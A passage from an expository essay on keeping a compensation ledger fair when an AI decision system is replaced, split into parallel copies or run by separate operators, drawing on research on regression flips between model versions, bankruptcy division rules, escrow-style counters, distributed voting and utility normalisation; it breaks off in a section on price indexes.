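A more capable successor may still handle parts of the ledger worse than the old model did. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In five updates between comparable versions, the new model got wrong between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, depending on the update and the test.

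| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Share of old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH (harder maths) | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 | 55.2% |

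Accuracy rose in every row, so an operator who looked only at averages would have approved all five updates. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and dated from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Some flips are also less serious than they look, because each model answered each question only once and some of the old model's correct multiple-choice answers were lucky guesses.

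Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips. They started with the new model's confidence in its answer and checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction. Confidence alone was usually enough for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text often helped, but the benefit varied between updates, and sometimes the comparison made predictions worse. Sheng and Lu hypothesise that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, which confidence describes well, while a long solution can be fluent throughout and wrong in a single step. Combining several comparisons between versions rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

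They then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. In one of three trials, this recovered 29 per cent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, using the same kind of signal to choose the questions brought no net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied a task closer to administrative judgement. Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama were given the same prompts and graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared the grades with human ones. With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-4o mini was right and GPT-5 mini was wrong in 28.0 per cent of cases. The equivalent figure was 22.6 per cent from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 6.7 per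 cent from Llama 3 to 3.1, and 2.3 per cent from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

These rates are not comparable with Sheng and Lu's. The paper describes them as shares of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with shares of all cases. GPT's accuracy fell by about 21 points, from roughly 58 per cent, whereas losing 28 per cent of the correct grades would have lowered it by only 16 points. As a share of the older model's correct grades, which is the measure Sheng and Lu use, Llama's 6.7 per cent becomes roughly 29 per cent.

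The other prompt made the models grade each passage against a list of questions. In 18.3 per cent of the regressions analysed for this prompt, all from Gemini Flash models, the newer version reasoned correctly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. By analogy, a model could explain correctly that South has the largest claim and then choose North's project, so an operator should test the model's decisions rather than its explanations. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab recommend checking prompts against human judgements after every update.

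Both studies compare versions within a family, so they are of little use to an operator changing suppliers. *RAGFlip* (2026) is more relevant because it examines the queries that get worse results when an independently trained search component replaces an existing one.

None of these studies measures fairness. Applying them to compensation assumes that an update can disturb a model's response to a ledger much as it disturbs its answers to questions. This is plausible if the model reads the ledger itself, but less so if a separate program applies a fixed formula to it. A benchmark also has an answer key. The old model's choices can't serve as one because they may have been wrong, so the operator's compensation rule has to determine when compensation is due.

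Another difference is that missed compensation stays in the ledger. If the new model fails to compensate South with probability f each time compensation is due, independently of the other times, it takes 1/(1 − f) decisions on average to compensate South for the first time. At f = 0.29, that is only 1.4 decisions. But if the overall flip rate is the same and the failures are caused by the way South's planners describe their projects, the model will probably fail the next time too, and South may never receive anything.

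### Handing over the ledger

The procedure below combines ordinary bookkeeping with the kind of test used in these studies. It is a proposal by analogy, not an established standard.

1. Freeze the ledger. The operator chooses the last decision that counts as the old model's and saves the ledger as it stands after that decision. If the city can't stop deciding during the changeover, the operator lists the new decisions separately and adds them later.
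2. Reconcile the ledger with the decision log. The operator recalculates every balance from the decisions and their actual results, and corrects errors such as a cancelled project that the ledger still counts as a benefit.
3. State the opening balances. The operator publishes them and gives the districts time to object. The statement includes North's surplus, the guarantees, the date of each loss and the settings of the compensation formula. If the new model measures utility on another scale, the balances also need converting.
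4. Run the old and new models on identical ledger states. Both get the same options and the same balances, including unusual ones such as a very large debt or none at all. If a model's choices vary by chance, the operator repeats each test.
5. Count the cases in which a payment was due and only the old model would have made it, separately for each district.
6. Compare the count with a limit for approval. The operator must set this limit before seeing the results.

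Leaving North's surplus out of the opening balances would create new claims. If North is 18 ahead and the operator resets its balance to zero, North will be owed compensation after its next loss and will compete with South for repayment.

Step 5 needs separate counts because an average can hide a loss to one district. Suppose the operator tests 100 ledger states in which South should receive a payment and 100 in which East should.

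| District due a payment | Old model pays | New model pays | Only the old model pays | Only the new model pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 90 | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| East | 80 | 96 | 2 | 18 |
| Both together | 170 | 176 | 14 | 20 |

The new model makes more of the required payments overall, but it misses 12 of the 90 that South would have received from the old one. It would meet a 10 per cent limit on such misses for the two districts together, since it misses 14 of 170, or about 8 per cent, but it would exceed the same limit applied to each district, since South's rate is 13 per cent. The operator should also test states in which nobody has a claim, because a model that always favoured South would pass every test of whether South gets paid.

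The tests should include easy cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that flips can affect cases a model handles with high confidence as well as borderline ones. A new model might respond correctly to a debt of 4 and fail at 40 if its training contained no debts that large.

A fixed limit has a precedent in earlier work by Xie and colleagues. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes that work as treating an update as an optimisation problem in which the flip rate must be zero or stay below a chosen constant. Testing can't prove that the rate is zero. If 100 representative, independent cases produce no flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases with no flips.

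If the new model fails, the operator can revise the model's instructions, train it further or move the compensation formula into a separate program, then repeat the test. The operator can keep using the old model for the affected cases only while the supplier still offers it. An operator that expects to change suppliers should therefore record the old model's choices on a standard set of ledger states while it still has access.

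### Losses caused by the predecessor's mistakes

A debt remains when the model is replaced, even if it arose from the old model's mistake, such as overestimating what a project would do for South. The operator guaranteed South a minimum whatever the cause of a shortfall, and changing the model doesn't cancel that guarantee. Making up the shortfall could make the new model look biased, though it didn't make the mistake. To judge the new model fairly, an auditor can label the opening balances as inherited and measure only what happens after the handover.

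North's residents have a better objection, since they lose decisions because of an error they didn't make. If the error gave North projects that should have gone to South, North has already had the benefit, and repayment only takes some of it back. The objection is stronger if the error benefited nobody.

Suppose that, in the earlier city with only North and South, the old model's first choice turns out to be useless to both. Each district then has a debt of 4, and neither has a surplus. If the new model alternates, each district has 20 after four more rounds, which is exactly its guarantee for all five. But the districts have covered their own debts with the surplus that alternation would otherwise have given them. The operator has the strongest reason to compensate them from its own resources in this case.

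A mistake can also harm a district without creating a debt. If the old model undervalued South's projects and chose them in only four rounds out of ten, South would have 40, which is exactly its guarantee. An accurate model that alternated would have given it 50. Adding the missing 10 to the ledger would in effect retroactively raise South's guarantee from 4 to 5 per round. South may well deserve compensation for the error, but the operator should record that claim separately from the debt because it depends on showing what an accurate model would have chosen.

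### When debts exceed what the remaining decisions can pay

Before retiring a model without a successor, the operator has to work out how much the remaining decisions can give groups beyond their current guarantees. Suppose ten small decisions remain in the four-district city, and each can give one district 1 more than its guarantee while the others get exactly theirs. The capacity to reduce debts is then 10, but the debts of 12, 6 and 2 total 20.

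Economists call this a claims problem. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces its formal study to Barry O'Neill, whose *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980) appeared in a journal in 1982. Nobody may receive less than zero or more than their claim, and the awards must add up to the capacity. Three standard rules each depend on a single number λ, chosen so that the awards have the right total:

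- Proportional division gives each claimant λ times the claim.
- Equal awards gives each claimant λ, or the whole claim if that is smaller.
- Equal losses gives each claimant the claim minus λ, or nothing if that is negative.

In the example, λ is 1/2 for proportional division and 4 for the other two.

| Rule | South (owed 12) | East (owed 6) | West (owed 2) | Largest debt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
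| Proportional division | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Equal awards | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Equal losses | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Smallest debt first | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Paying the smallest debt first clears two of the three debts, which might look good in a report, but leaves most of South's claim unpaid. Equal awards pays West in full and divides the rest evenly. Thomson reports that it distributes awards more evenly than any other rule. But the city's guarantee covers all decisions so far, not only the last ten. By that standard, equal losses is the most even-handed of the four because it keeps the largest remaining shortfall as small as possible. It also directs each payment to whoever is furthest behind, as many ledgers already do. However, it gives West nothing, although 2 would pay it in full.

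Proportional division treats every unit of debt alike, so a district can't gain by redrawing boundaries. Under equal awards, splitting South into two districts owed 6 each would raise their combined award from 4 to 5.33.

*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rules. Each claimant first gets a fixed amount, or their whole claim if it is smaller. The claimants then share the rest in proportion to what each is still owed. With a fixed amount of 2, South gets 4.86, East 3.14 and West 2.

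Another compromise comes from the Babylonian Talmud. In one passage, two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment and they split the contested half equally, so the first gets 3/4 and the second gets 1/4. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) proves that for any number of creditors there is exactly one division in which every pair shares its combined award in this way.

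In the example, that division is 6, 3 and 1. South and East receive 9 between them. East claims only 6 of this, so it concedes 3 to South, and they split the other 6 equally, which gives South 6 and East 3. The result matches proportional division only because the capacity is half the total debt. With a capacity of 7, the Talmudic rule gives 3, 3 and 1, while proportional division gives 4.2, 2.1 and 0.7. When the capacity is less than half the total debt, the Talmudic rule divides awards equally, but no claimant gets more than half its claim. When the capacity is more than half, the rule divides losses in the same way. Aumann and Maschler suggest that people think about what they get when they recover less than half of a debt, and about what they lose when they recover more.

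The operator may also be wrong about the number of decisions left. Suppose it has given the groups 6, 3 and 1 units when the supplier postpones the retirement and four more units become available. With any of the first three rules in the table, the operator can apply the rule to the remaining claims and get the same totals as if it had known the capacity from the start. With the Talmudic rule, using the remaining claims, also 6, 3 and 1, gives totals of 8, 4.5 and 1.5, while using the original claims gives 9.5, 3.5 and 1. An operator that uses this rule must therefore keep the original claims on record until compensation is complete.

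In surveys, people don't always consider the same rule fair. Thomson describes a study by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which people leaned towards proportional division when a bankrupt firm owed money to investors, and towards equal awards when retirees could not receive the pensions promised to them. A city's debt to its districts is more like the pensions, but only loosely. The operator should choose a rule before anyone knows which districts will have the large claims.

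All these divisions assume that the operator can compensate districts in small units. If a single large project remains, only one district can have it. The operator could then hold a lottery based on O'Neill's random arrival rule. Under this rule, claimants arrive in random order and each takes its full claim until nothing is left. Each claimant is then awarded its average over all possible orders. In the example with ten small decisions, this again gives 6, 3 and 1. If the operator drew one order instead of awarding the averages, West would get nothing half the time.

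Each of these rules leaves 10 of the 20 outstanding. The rules divide this shortfall among the districts but don't cancel it, so under proportional division the closing statement should list remaining debts of 6 to South, 3 to East and 1 to West. The operator could settle these debts in another form or enter them as opening balances if it deploys another system.

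## Splitting the ledger among copies that run in parallel

An operator can also keep its model and run several copies at once, for example to plan repairs, buses and parks separately. This creates a problem that replacement doesn't, because several copies can now compensate the same group for the same loss.

Suppose the system owes South 12 when the operator splits it into three copies. As before, two of South's projects, at 6 each, would clear this debt.

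If each of the three copies inherits the whole ledger, each favours South twice. South then receives 36 towards a debt of 12, and the extra 24 comes from decisions that other districts would have won. Every copy's ledger ends at zero, so an auditor who checks each copy separately finds nothing wrong. Copying also triples surpluses, so if North was 18 ahead at the fork, the three ledgers total 54 against it.

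If each copy inherits a debt of 4 instead, the parts add up correctly, but South may not receive the full amount. When the operator shuts down a copy, its 4 are lost unless someone has recorded them elsewhere. A copy that plans North's harbour may never make a decision that could benefit South. Each part is also smaller than the 6 that a project provides. South receives 18 if all three copies choose its project anyway, and nothing if each waits until it owes 6.

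### A shared ledger that updates late

The copies could all read one ledger. If it updates only from time to time, however, several copies may pay the same debt before the record changes. Let n be the number of copies, r the most decisions that any copy makes between updates, and a the most that one decision can take off the debt. D is the debt at the last update. Each copy deducts its own payments at once but receives the others' entries only at the next update, so it pays at most D and at most r · a. Together the copies pay at most n times the smaller of these amounts, and therefore

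overpayment ≤ n · min(D, r · a) − D ≤ (n − 1) · r · a.

The worst case occurs when D equals r · a. With three copies, two decisions per update and payments of 6, the overpayment can reach 24, as much as if each copy had inherited the whole ledger. With one decision per update, a debt of 12 leads to an overpayment of at most 6, but a debt of 6 can lead to one of 12. (If a copy can't scale down its last payment, the bound rises by up to a, which a single system could also overpay.)

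Unlike separate ledgers, a shared one at least shows the overcompensation after the update, and later decisions can correct it. But all the copies receive the update at the same time, so they may all start favoring North at once and overcompensate it instead.

The copies can avoid this by taking turns to check and update the ledger before every decision. For a city that makes a few decisions a week, that is the simplest solution. Taking turns is harder for systems that answer many requests per second. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) examines how to share several machines running a language model among competing clients. With eight copies of the model, a central scheduler that kept its records synchronised with every machine increased text generation time by around 40 per cent.

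The paper's alternative lets each machine keep its own record of what each client is due, while a dispatcher limits how much of a client's work goes to any one machine. For clients that always have requests waiting, the gap between the best-served and the worst-served is then at most

2 · |W| · (U + Q),

where |W| is the number of machines, U is how far a client can overdraw its allowance and Q is the size of each new allowance. Like the overpayment above, the limit grows with the number of copies.

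### Reserving part of the debt

Database designers faced a similar problem with warehouse stock. Many sales reduce the same stock count, and some take a long time to complete. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), Patrick O'Neil proposed that each sale first reserve the quantity it might need, then use what it needs and return the rest. The database tracks the lowest level the stock could reach if every reservation were used in full, and refuses any reservation that would take this level below a set limit.

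In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100 and one sale reserves 50. A second sale tries to reserve another 50, on condition that at least 20 remain. The database rejects this because nothing would be left if both sales were completed. The second sale then reserves 20 instead, and when it fails, the 20 go back into stock.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to spread such reservations over several copies of a database. Its bounded counter treats the distance between a number and its limit as a set of rights. If a stock of 40 must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights, and three data centres might hold 10 each. A data centre can use its own rights without contacting the others. When it runs low, it sends a request to a data centre with more rights for half the difference between their holdings.

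Only the data centre concerned records what it has used or given away, so no central authority is necessary. Its records may not yet include rights that another has sent it, but that can only make it allow less than it could. When two data centres compare records, they keep the higher figure for each entry, so a message that arrives twice doesn't count twice.

Balegas and colleagues tested this with a counter that started at 6,000. The bounded counter never exceeded the limit, but a version that only checked the total before each deduction did, and the excess grew with the number of clients. *Stingray* (2025) uses the same idea for cryptocurrency accounts, to process payments without first reaching a consensus among the computers that validate them.

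Some division of this kind is unavoidable if copies must keep working while out of contact. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, consider AI agents that share a spending limit. If two agents can't communicate and the last unit of the budget is assigned to neither, each may spend it without knowing what the other has done. The only safe arrangement is to assign the unit to one of them beforehand. By analogy, if copies that are out of contact are all free to settle an undivided debt, they may compensate the same group twice.

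### Rules for forks, merges and shutdowns

When an AI system compensates groups, the reserved quantity is the part of the owed compensation that a copy may provide. The rules below follow from these database methods, but no one has tested them on an AI system that compensates groups.

- **Fork.** The operator divides every debt and surplus so that the parts add up to the original, and records the division outside the copies. If payments come in units of 6, two copies each take 6 of South's debt and the third takes none.
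- **Payment.** A copy reserves the amount before it decides and records it as paid once South has the benefit. If its part is too small for the project, it asks another copy for more.
- **New losses.** Any copy can record a new loss at once, provided that each loss has its own reference number to prevent duplicates. This follows an example in *Just-Right Consistency* (2018), where a health system's budget must stay above zero. Incoming money can't break that limit, so only purchases need to draw on a reserved share.
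- **Merge.** The operator adds parts together only if they come from the same fork and don't overlap. If one copy is a restored backup of another, both may show the same debt of 6, and the total is still 6.
- **Shutdown.** A copy passes its unpaid part to the others before it stops. If it fails without warning, the operator uses the outside record to work out what it still owed and reassigns that amount.

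A sudden failure can leave it unclear whether a payment went through. Zhu and Wang give an example in which two agents may each make one payment. The first agent's confirmation gets lost, so the controller assumes that the payment failed and transfers the permission to the second agent, which then makes two payments. The first payment then goes through, making three payments under a limit of two. Zhu and Wang would keep counting the first payment against the first agent's limit until there is proof that it failed, however long that takes.

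This is safe for a spending limit, because unspent budget doesn't break the limit, but South never collects a debt that stays reserved indefinitely. The operator therefore needs a deadline for settling doubtful payments. A city can usually find out whether it approved a project. If it can't, it may be better to risk paying twice, because the ledger can correct an overpayment in later rounds, while South may have no way to reopen a debt that the operator has marked as paid.

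The operator must also prevent debts from getting stuck in copies that seldom deal with South. It can divide the debt by expected contact:

part for copy i = D · c_i / (c_1 + … + c_n),

where c_i is the most that copy i expects to be able to pay South before the next rebalancing. Suppose the copies make small decisions, each able to give South 1 above its guarantee, and expect to make 16, 6 and 2 such decisions in the coming month. South's debt of 12 then divides into 8, 3 and 1, and each copy can clear its part with half of those decisions. With equal parts of 4, the third copy would still owe 2 at the end of the month. Balegas and colleagues' rule of transferring half the difference would push the parts towards equality, so the operator would have to adapt it. Forecasts can also be wrong, so any part still unpaid at the end of the month should return to a common pool for a new division.

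### Fair copies can add up to an unfair whole

Even if the debts add up, the copies may each decide well and still produce a bad result overall. The theory of distributed voting covers this problem in elections where separate groups each choose a winner and a second vote decides among those winners, as in US presidential elections. The theory applies when each copy recommends an option for a single decision.

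*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) gives an example with seven voters and three options. Here, the voters are citizens served by three copies of the system, which know their exact utilities. Each copy recommends the option with the highest welfare for its own citizens, and its recommendation is weighted by the number of citizens it serves.

| Citizens | Welfare from A | Welfare from B | Welfare from C | Recommendation |
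|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 (3 citizens) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | C |
| Copy 2 (2 citizens) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Copy 3 (2 citizens) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | B |
| All seven | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | |

Option C wins by 3 to 2 to 2, although it has the lowest total welfare. A single system with the same information would have chosen A, which is about 2.8 times as good.

The loss can be larger. With m options, k equal groups and utilities that add up to 1 for each citizen, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove a worst-case distortion of 1 + mk/2, even when every group picks the best option for its own members. For four options and three copies, that is 7. In the worst case, the first copy's citizens value all four options at about 1/4 but slightly prefer A. The second copy's citizens value only B, at 1. The third copy's citizens value B and C at about 1/2 each but slightly prefer C. The copies recommend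 A, B and C, and a tie-break may select A. B's average utilities in the three groups add up to 1/4 + 1 + 1/2, which is seven times A's total of 1/4. If each copy just counts its citizens' favourites, the bound rises to 1 + 3m²k/4, which is 37 here.

Combining the recommendations more cleverly would not help much without chance. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) shows that distortion still grows in proportion to k · m in that case, provided that each group picks any option all its members like best. Choosing one group's winner at random lowers this to the order of k. Some randomised rules, including random dictatorship, avoid the effect of the groups altogether. If the operator picks a copy with probability proportional to its number of citizens, and then one of those citizens at random, everyone has the same chance of deciding as under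 a single system.

Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, instead judge an option by its distance from each voter, where smaller is better. Without groups, the best voting rule that involves no chance keeps the average distance within 3 times the lowest possible. With groups, the best factor for such a rule is between 7 and 11. If only the second stage is random, the best factor is 5 − 2/k with k groups, and if both stages are random, it is about 3. Abam and colleagues also consider the average distance in the worst-off group, which is closer to a measure of fairness. The best factor for that measure is 5 without chance and 3 with chance in both stages.

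These losses arise because the copies have to agree on one outcome. When they decide separate matters, their welfare guarantees add up, as they do over successive rounds, but fairness guarantees don't add up as easily. In the city with 60 residents in North and 40 in South, a single system using Perpetual PAV gives South four of ten decisions. If ten copies with empty ledgers make one decision each, North wins all ten. Each copy still meets the proportional guarantee, because South's share of a single decision rounds down to zero.

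Debt caps multiply in the same way. If three copies alternate with a cap of 4 each and all start with North's project, South is short by 12 after the first round. A bounded counter suits this case exactly, because the copies may use up a cap but don't have to. To keep the total debt to South within 4, the operator can give one copy the right to let the debt reach 4. That copy may start with North's project, while the others must start with South's project or the compromise.

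### Copies run by different operators

Copies that each look unfair can also treat groups equally overall. If one copy always chooses North's project and another always chooses South's, the two districts benefit equally. An operator that runs both copies can see this in the combined ledger. But the copies may belong to a city council and a bus company that license the same commercial model and share no records.

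Suppose the council's system owes South 12 and has given North a surplus of 12, while the bus company's system owes North 12 and has given South a surplus of 12. The two systems could agree to cancel these balances against each other. Both debts would disappear at once, so neither district would risk a system stopping before compensating it. No one loses by this if the residents care only about their total benefit from both services and both systems measure that benefit in the same way.

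But a district's gain from buses may not make up for its loss of a library. Zhu and Wang don't allow agents to exchange one kind of budget for another unless an authorised contract sets the terms, and set-off needs a similar agreement. The residents who gained from the extra buses also may not be the ones who wanted the library. And if South gets more buses because fewer of its residents have cars, counting those buses against the library would penalise South for needing them.

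The council would have an even weaker case if it acted alone. In business, set-off normally cancels debts that two parties owe each other, but South owes the council nothing, because its surplus came from the bus company. If a housing association also owed South 12, it could point to the same surplus, and South would lose claims worth 24 because of a gain of 12. This is the double payment problem in reverse, and the solution is the same. Someone must reserve the surplus for one debt before anyone uses it. Unilateral set-off would also give each operator a reason to delay, in the hope that another would benefit South first.

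By default, then, each operator should settle its own debts. Set-off is defensible if both districts consent, the operators agree on an exchange rate before they know whom it will favour, and each confirms that its surplus is real and not already in use elsewhere. The operators would also need a common starting point, which existing technical schemes assume. Zhu and Wang combine only budgets that come from the same original grant, and Zahedi and Freeman's credits apply to a single pool of resources. The council and the bus company have neither a shared grant nor a shared pool, so they would first have to agree on opening balances, as one operator does when it replaces a model.

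## The unit of account when preferences and capabilities change

The council and the bus company need an exchange rate before they can set one balance against another. A single operator also needs one if South lost its library under an old model and a much better model compensates it years later. So far, the ledger has recorded utility as if a unit meant the same in every district and every year. Preferences alone don't justify that, so somebody has to choose the unit. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, point out that multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe.

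| Unit of the debt | What someone must measure | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | Whether each decision satisfied the group | A bench repays a library |
| Normalised utility | How strongly the group prefers each option, on a common scale | The debt depends on the list of options |
| Share of the best available outcome | The group's utility from the choice and from its own favourite | A full share of very little counts as full payment |
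| Money | Prices, or what people would pay | Prices change, and richer groups can pay more |
| Decision weight | The votes or priority each group has | Extra weight may change no decision |

Decision weight is the easiest to hand out but the least certain to help. In the city with 60 residents in North and 40 in South, South wins 64 to 60 if each of its residents gets 1.6 votes. If North grows to 70 residents, South loses every contested vote, even though the operator has given it the full weight recorded in the ledger.

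### A debt that depends on the list of options

A common way to put people on the same scale is to make each person's utilities add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) calls these unit-sum utilities. In the two-district example, South's utilities of 0, 10 and 4 add up to 14, so the guaranteed 4 becomes 4/14. The planners could then add a second design for South's project, also worth 10 to South and nothing to North.

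| Options on the list | Debt to South after one loss | What one win pays above the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Two projects and the compromise | 4/14, or 0.29 | 6/14, or 0.43 |
| The same, plus a second design for South | 4/24, or 0.17 | 6/24, or 0.25 |

Whoever writes the list controls the size of the debt by choosing when to include the second design, which nobody has to build. If it is on the list when South loses, it cuts the recorded debt by about 40 per cent. If it is on the list only when South wins, that win no longer clears the earlier debt of 0.29.

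Setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 removes the effect of duplicates but not of extremes. An absurd option that would leave both districts 10 units worse off stretches South's scale from 10 units to 20, so South's shortfall of 4 units shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, called adding up such utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" for this sort of reason. The scaling can also change which option wins. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has the higher total. If the first person's value for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins, though both people still rank those two options as before.

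Gonczarowski and Segev's remedy is to fix the scale using only undominated options, meaning those that no other option or lottery improves on for someone without hurting anyone else. Let max_i and min_i be person i's highest and lowest utility among these. The normalised welfare of option x is the average over all people of

(u_i(x) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i),

and the inefficiency of x is the gap between this average and the highest one possible. They prove that six axioms permit only this measure, apart from the choice of an overall unit. The absurd option now has no effect, and South's 4 stays at 0.4. But a new project worth 20 to South would still halve it, because that option is a real possibility. The measure is also meant for the total loss, not for who bears it, so using its unit in a ledger is an analogy.

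Rescaling afresh for every decision can also make recommendations circular. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that any method of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. When only two options are compared, every district's preference gets the same strength, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote. If three equal districts rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The article favours setting the scale once, across all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely they are. An operator that did this could no longer shrink a debt by padding one list of options. It would still depend on honest answers, since no reasonable normalisation is immune to lying, according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

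Multiplying the districts' utilities instead of adding them avoids the need for a common scale between districts. Ebadian and colleagues note that tripling all of one person's utilities doesn't change which outcome has the highest product. But each district's own scale must still stay the same from year to year. South's total adds old utilities to new ones, so if its scale triples halfway through, the total mixes two units.

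### How good an outcome must be to count as a win

Counting the rounds that satisfy a person avoids utilities, but someone must still decide how low an option can rank and still count as satisfying. This decision matters even when the options are only North, South and the compromise. If only first choices count, each district should win half the rounds. If second choices count too, everyone accepts the compromise every time, and extended justified representation requires at least one resident to accept every winner. No sequence meets both demands, because each district rejects the other's project.

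Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, use this pattern of rankings to show that extended justified representation is not always possible under all thresholds at once. They then ask which weaker guarantees survive. A threshold of r means that a voter accepts the top r options. In their "rank" version, the threshold is the same for all n voters but may differ between rounds, and a single sequence of winners must be fair for every possible choice of thresholds. Two of the conditions are:

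- Rank-JR: if a group of at least n/k voters shares an acceptable option in k rounds, some member must accept the winner in at least one round.
- Rank-PSC: if a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters accepts exactly the same set of options in each of k rounds, some member must accept the winner in at least ℓ rounds.

According to Theorem 4.2 of the paper, there is at least one static, one-dimensional Euclidean profile for which every possible sequence of winners violates both rank-JR and rank-PSC. Rank-PJR, the proportional version of rank-JR, is therefore not always attainable either. A profile is a full set of voters' rankings. It is static if the rankings are the same in every round, and one-dimensional Euclidean if voters and options have positions on a line and voters rank options by distance.

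The proof uses 12 voters, 12 options and five rounds. The options form three blocks of four, and the blocks are far apart on the line. Each voter has a different first choice and ranks the four options in that choice's block above all the others.

1. With five rounds and three blocks, some block wins at most once. At least three of its four voters never see their first choice win.
2. Set the threshold to 4 in every round that another block wins. The three voters then accept exactly their own block's four options, and not the winner.
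3. If their block wins a round, set the threshold to 1 there. Each of the three accepts only a first choice that never wins.
4. The three agree in at least four rounds and make up a quarter of the voters, so they deserve one win. They have none.

The impossibility comes from choosing the thresholds after seeing the winners. It doesn't come from changing preferences or an unknown future, since the rankings never change and the rule may use all of them from the start. The table shows what Hazon and colleagues prove for other cases.

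| Threshold | Groups that agree in only some rounds | Groups that agree in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all voters and rounds | Proportional guarantee, if the rule knows all preferences in advance | Proportional guarantee, if the rule knows the number of rounds |
| Same for all voters, may vary by round | Even one win is not always possible | Proportional guarantee, if the rule knows the number of rounds |
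| May vary by voter and round | Even one win is not always possible | Even one win is not always possible |

An operator that counts debts in rounds should therefore fix the threshold before each vote. If it announces in advance that only first choices count as wins, the results for approval votes apply instead of the impossibility. The remaining danger is a threshold so generous that nearly every decision counts as a win for South.

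### When the successor can do more

Suppose the operator owes South 4. While South's project is worth 10, that debt equals 0.4 of a win. Then a new model takes over, and its projects are worth 30 to the district that gets them.

| | Before | Debt kept in utility | Debt kept as a share of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of one win | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Debt to South | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Share of a win | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

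The operator must first find out whether anything has improved, which it can do by scoring the old designs with the new model. If the old library now scores 30 as well, only the scale has changed, and the debt converts to 12 without further argument. If the old library still scores 10 and the new design scores 30, residents gain more from a win than before.

In that case the answer depends on what the debt is for. If it repairs a loss, the operator owes 4, because South fell 4 short of what the guarantee promised and better projects later don't make that shortfall larger. If it restores a share of influence, the operator owes 12, because South was entitled to a certain share of the decisions and lost 0.4 of one. Getting back 0.13 would leave most of that lost influence with North.

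Both readings are defensible, but the operator has to pick one before it knows which requires less compensation. If the new projects were worth only 5, repair would still require 4, or 0.8 of a win, while the same share would require 2. An operator free to switch would owe 4 after an improvement and 2 after a decline. An operator that uses normalised units makes the choice without noticing. Under Gonczarowski and Segev's scale, the range triples along with the value of the projects, so 0.4 stays 0.4 and the operator owes 12.

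For a city's guarantee, one reading suits the old debt and the other suits future rounds. The old debt measures a loss that has already happened, which favours keeping it at 4. But if the guarantee for future rounds also stays at 4, it becomes very weak. South would be guaranteed 28 over seven rounds, so one project worth 30 would cover it, and North could win the other six rounds. The operator should therefore restate the future guarantee as a share of what the new model can deliver and leave the old debt at 4.

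### Price indexes

Money debts raise the same question. An operator that owes South 100 could adjust the sum for inflation, but the adjustment depends on which purchases the operator uses to measure prices. Suppose South would have spent the 100 on equal amounts of park care and bus services, and bus services have since become cheaper while park care has become more expensive.

| | Price then | Quantity then | Price now | Quantity now |
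|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park care | 10 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Bus services | 10 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

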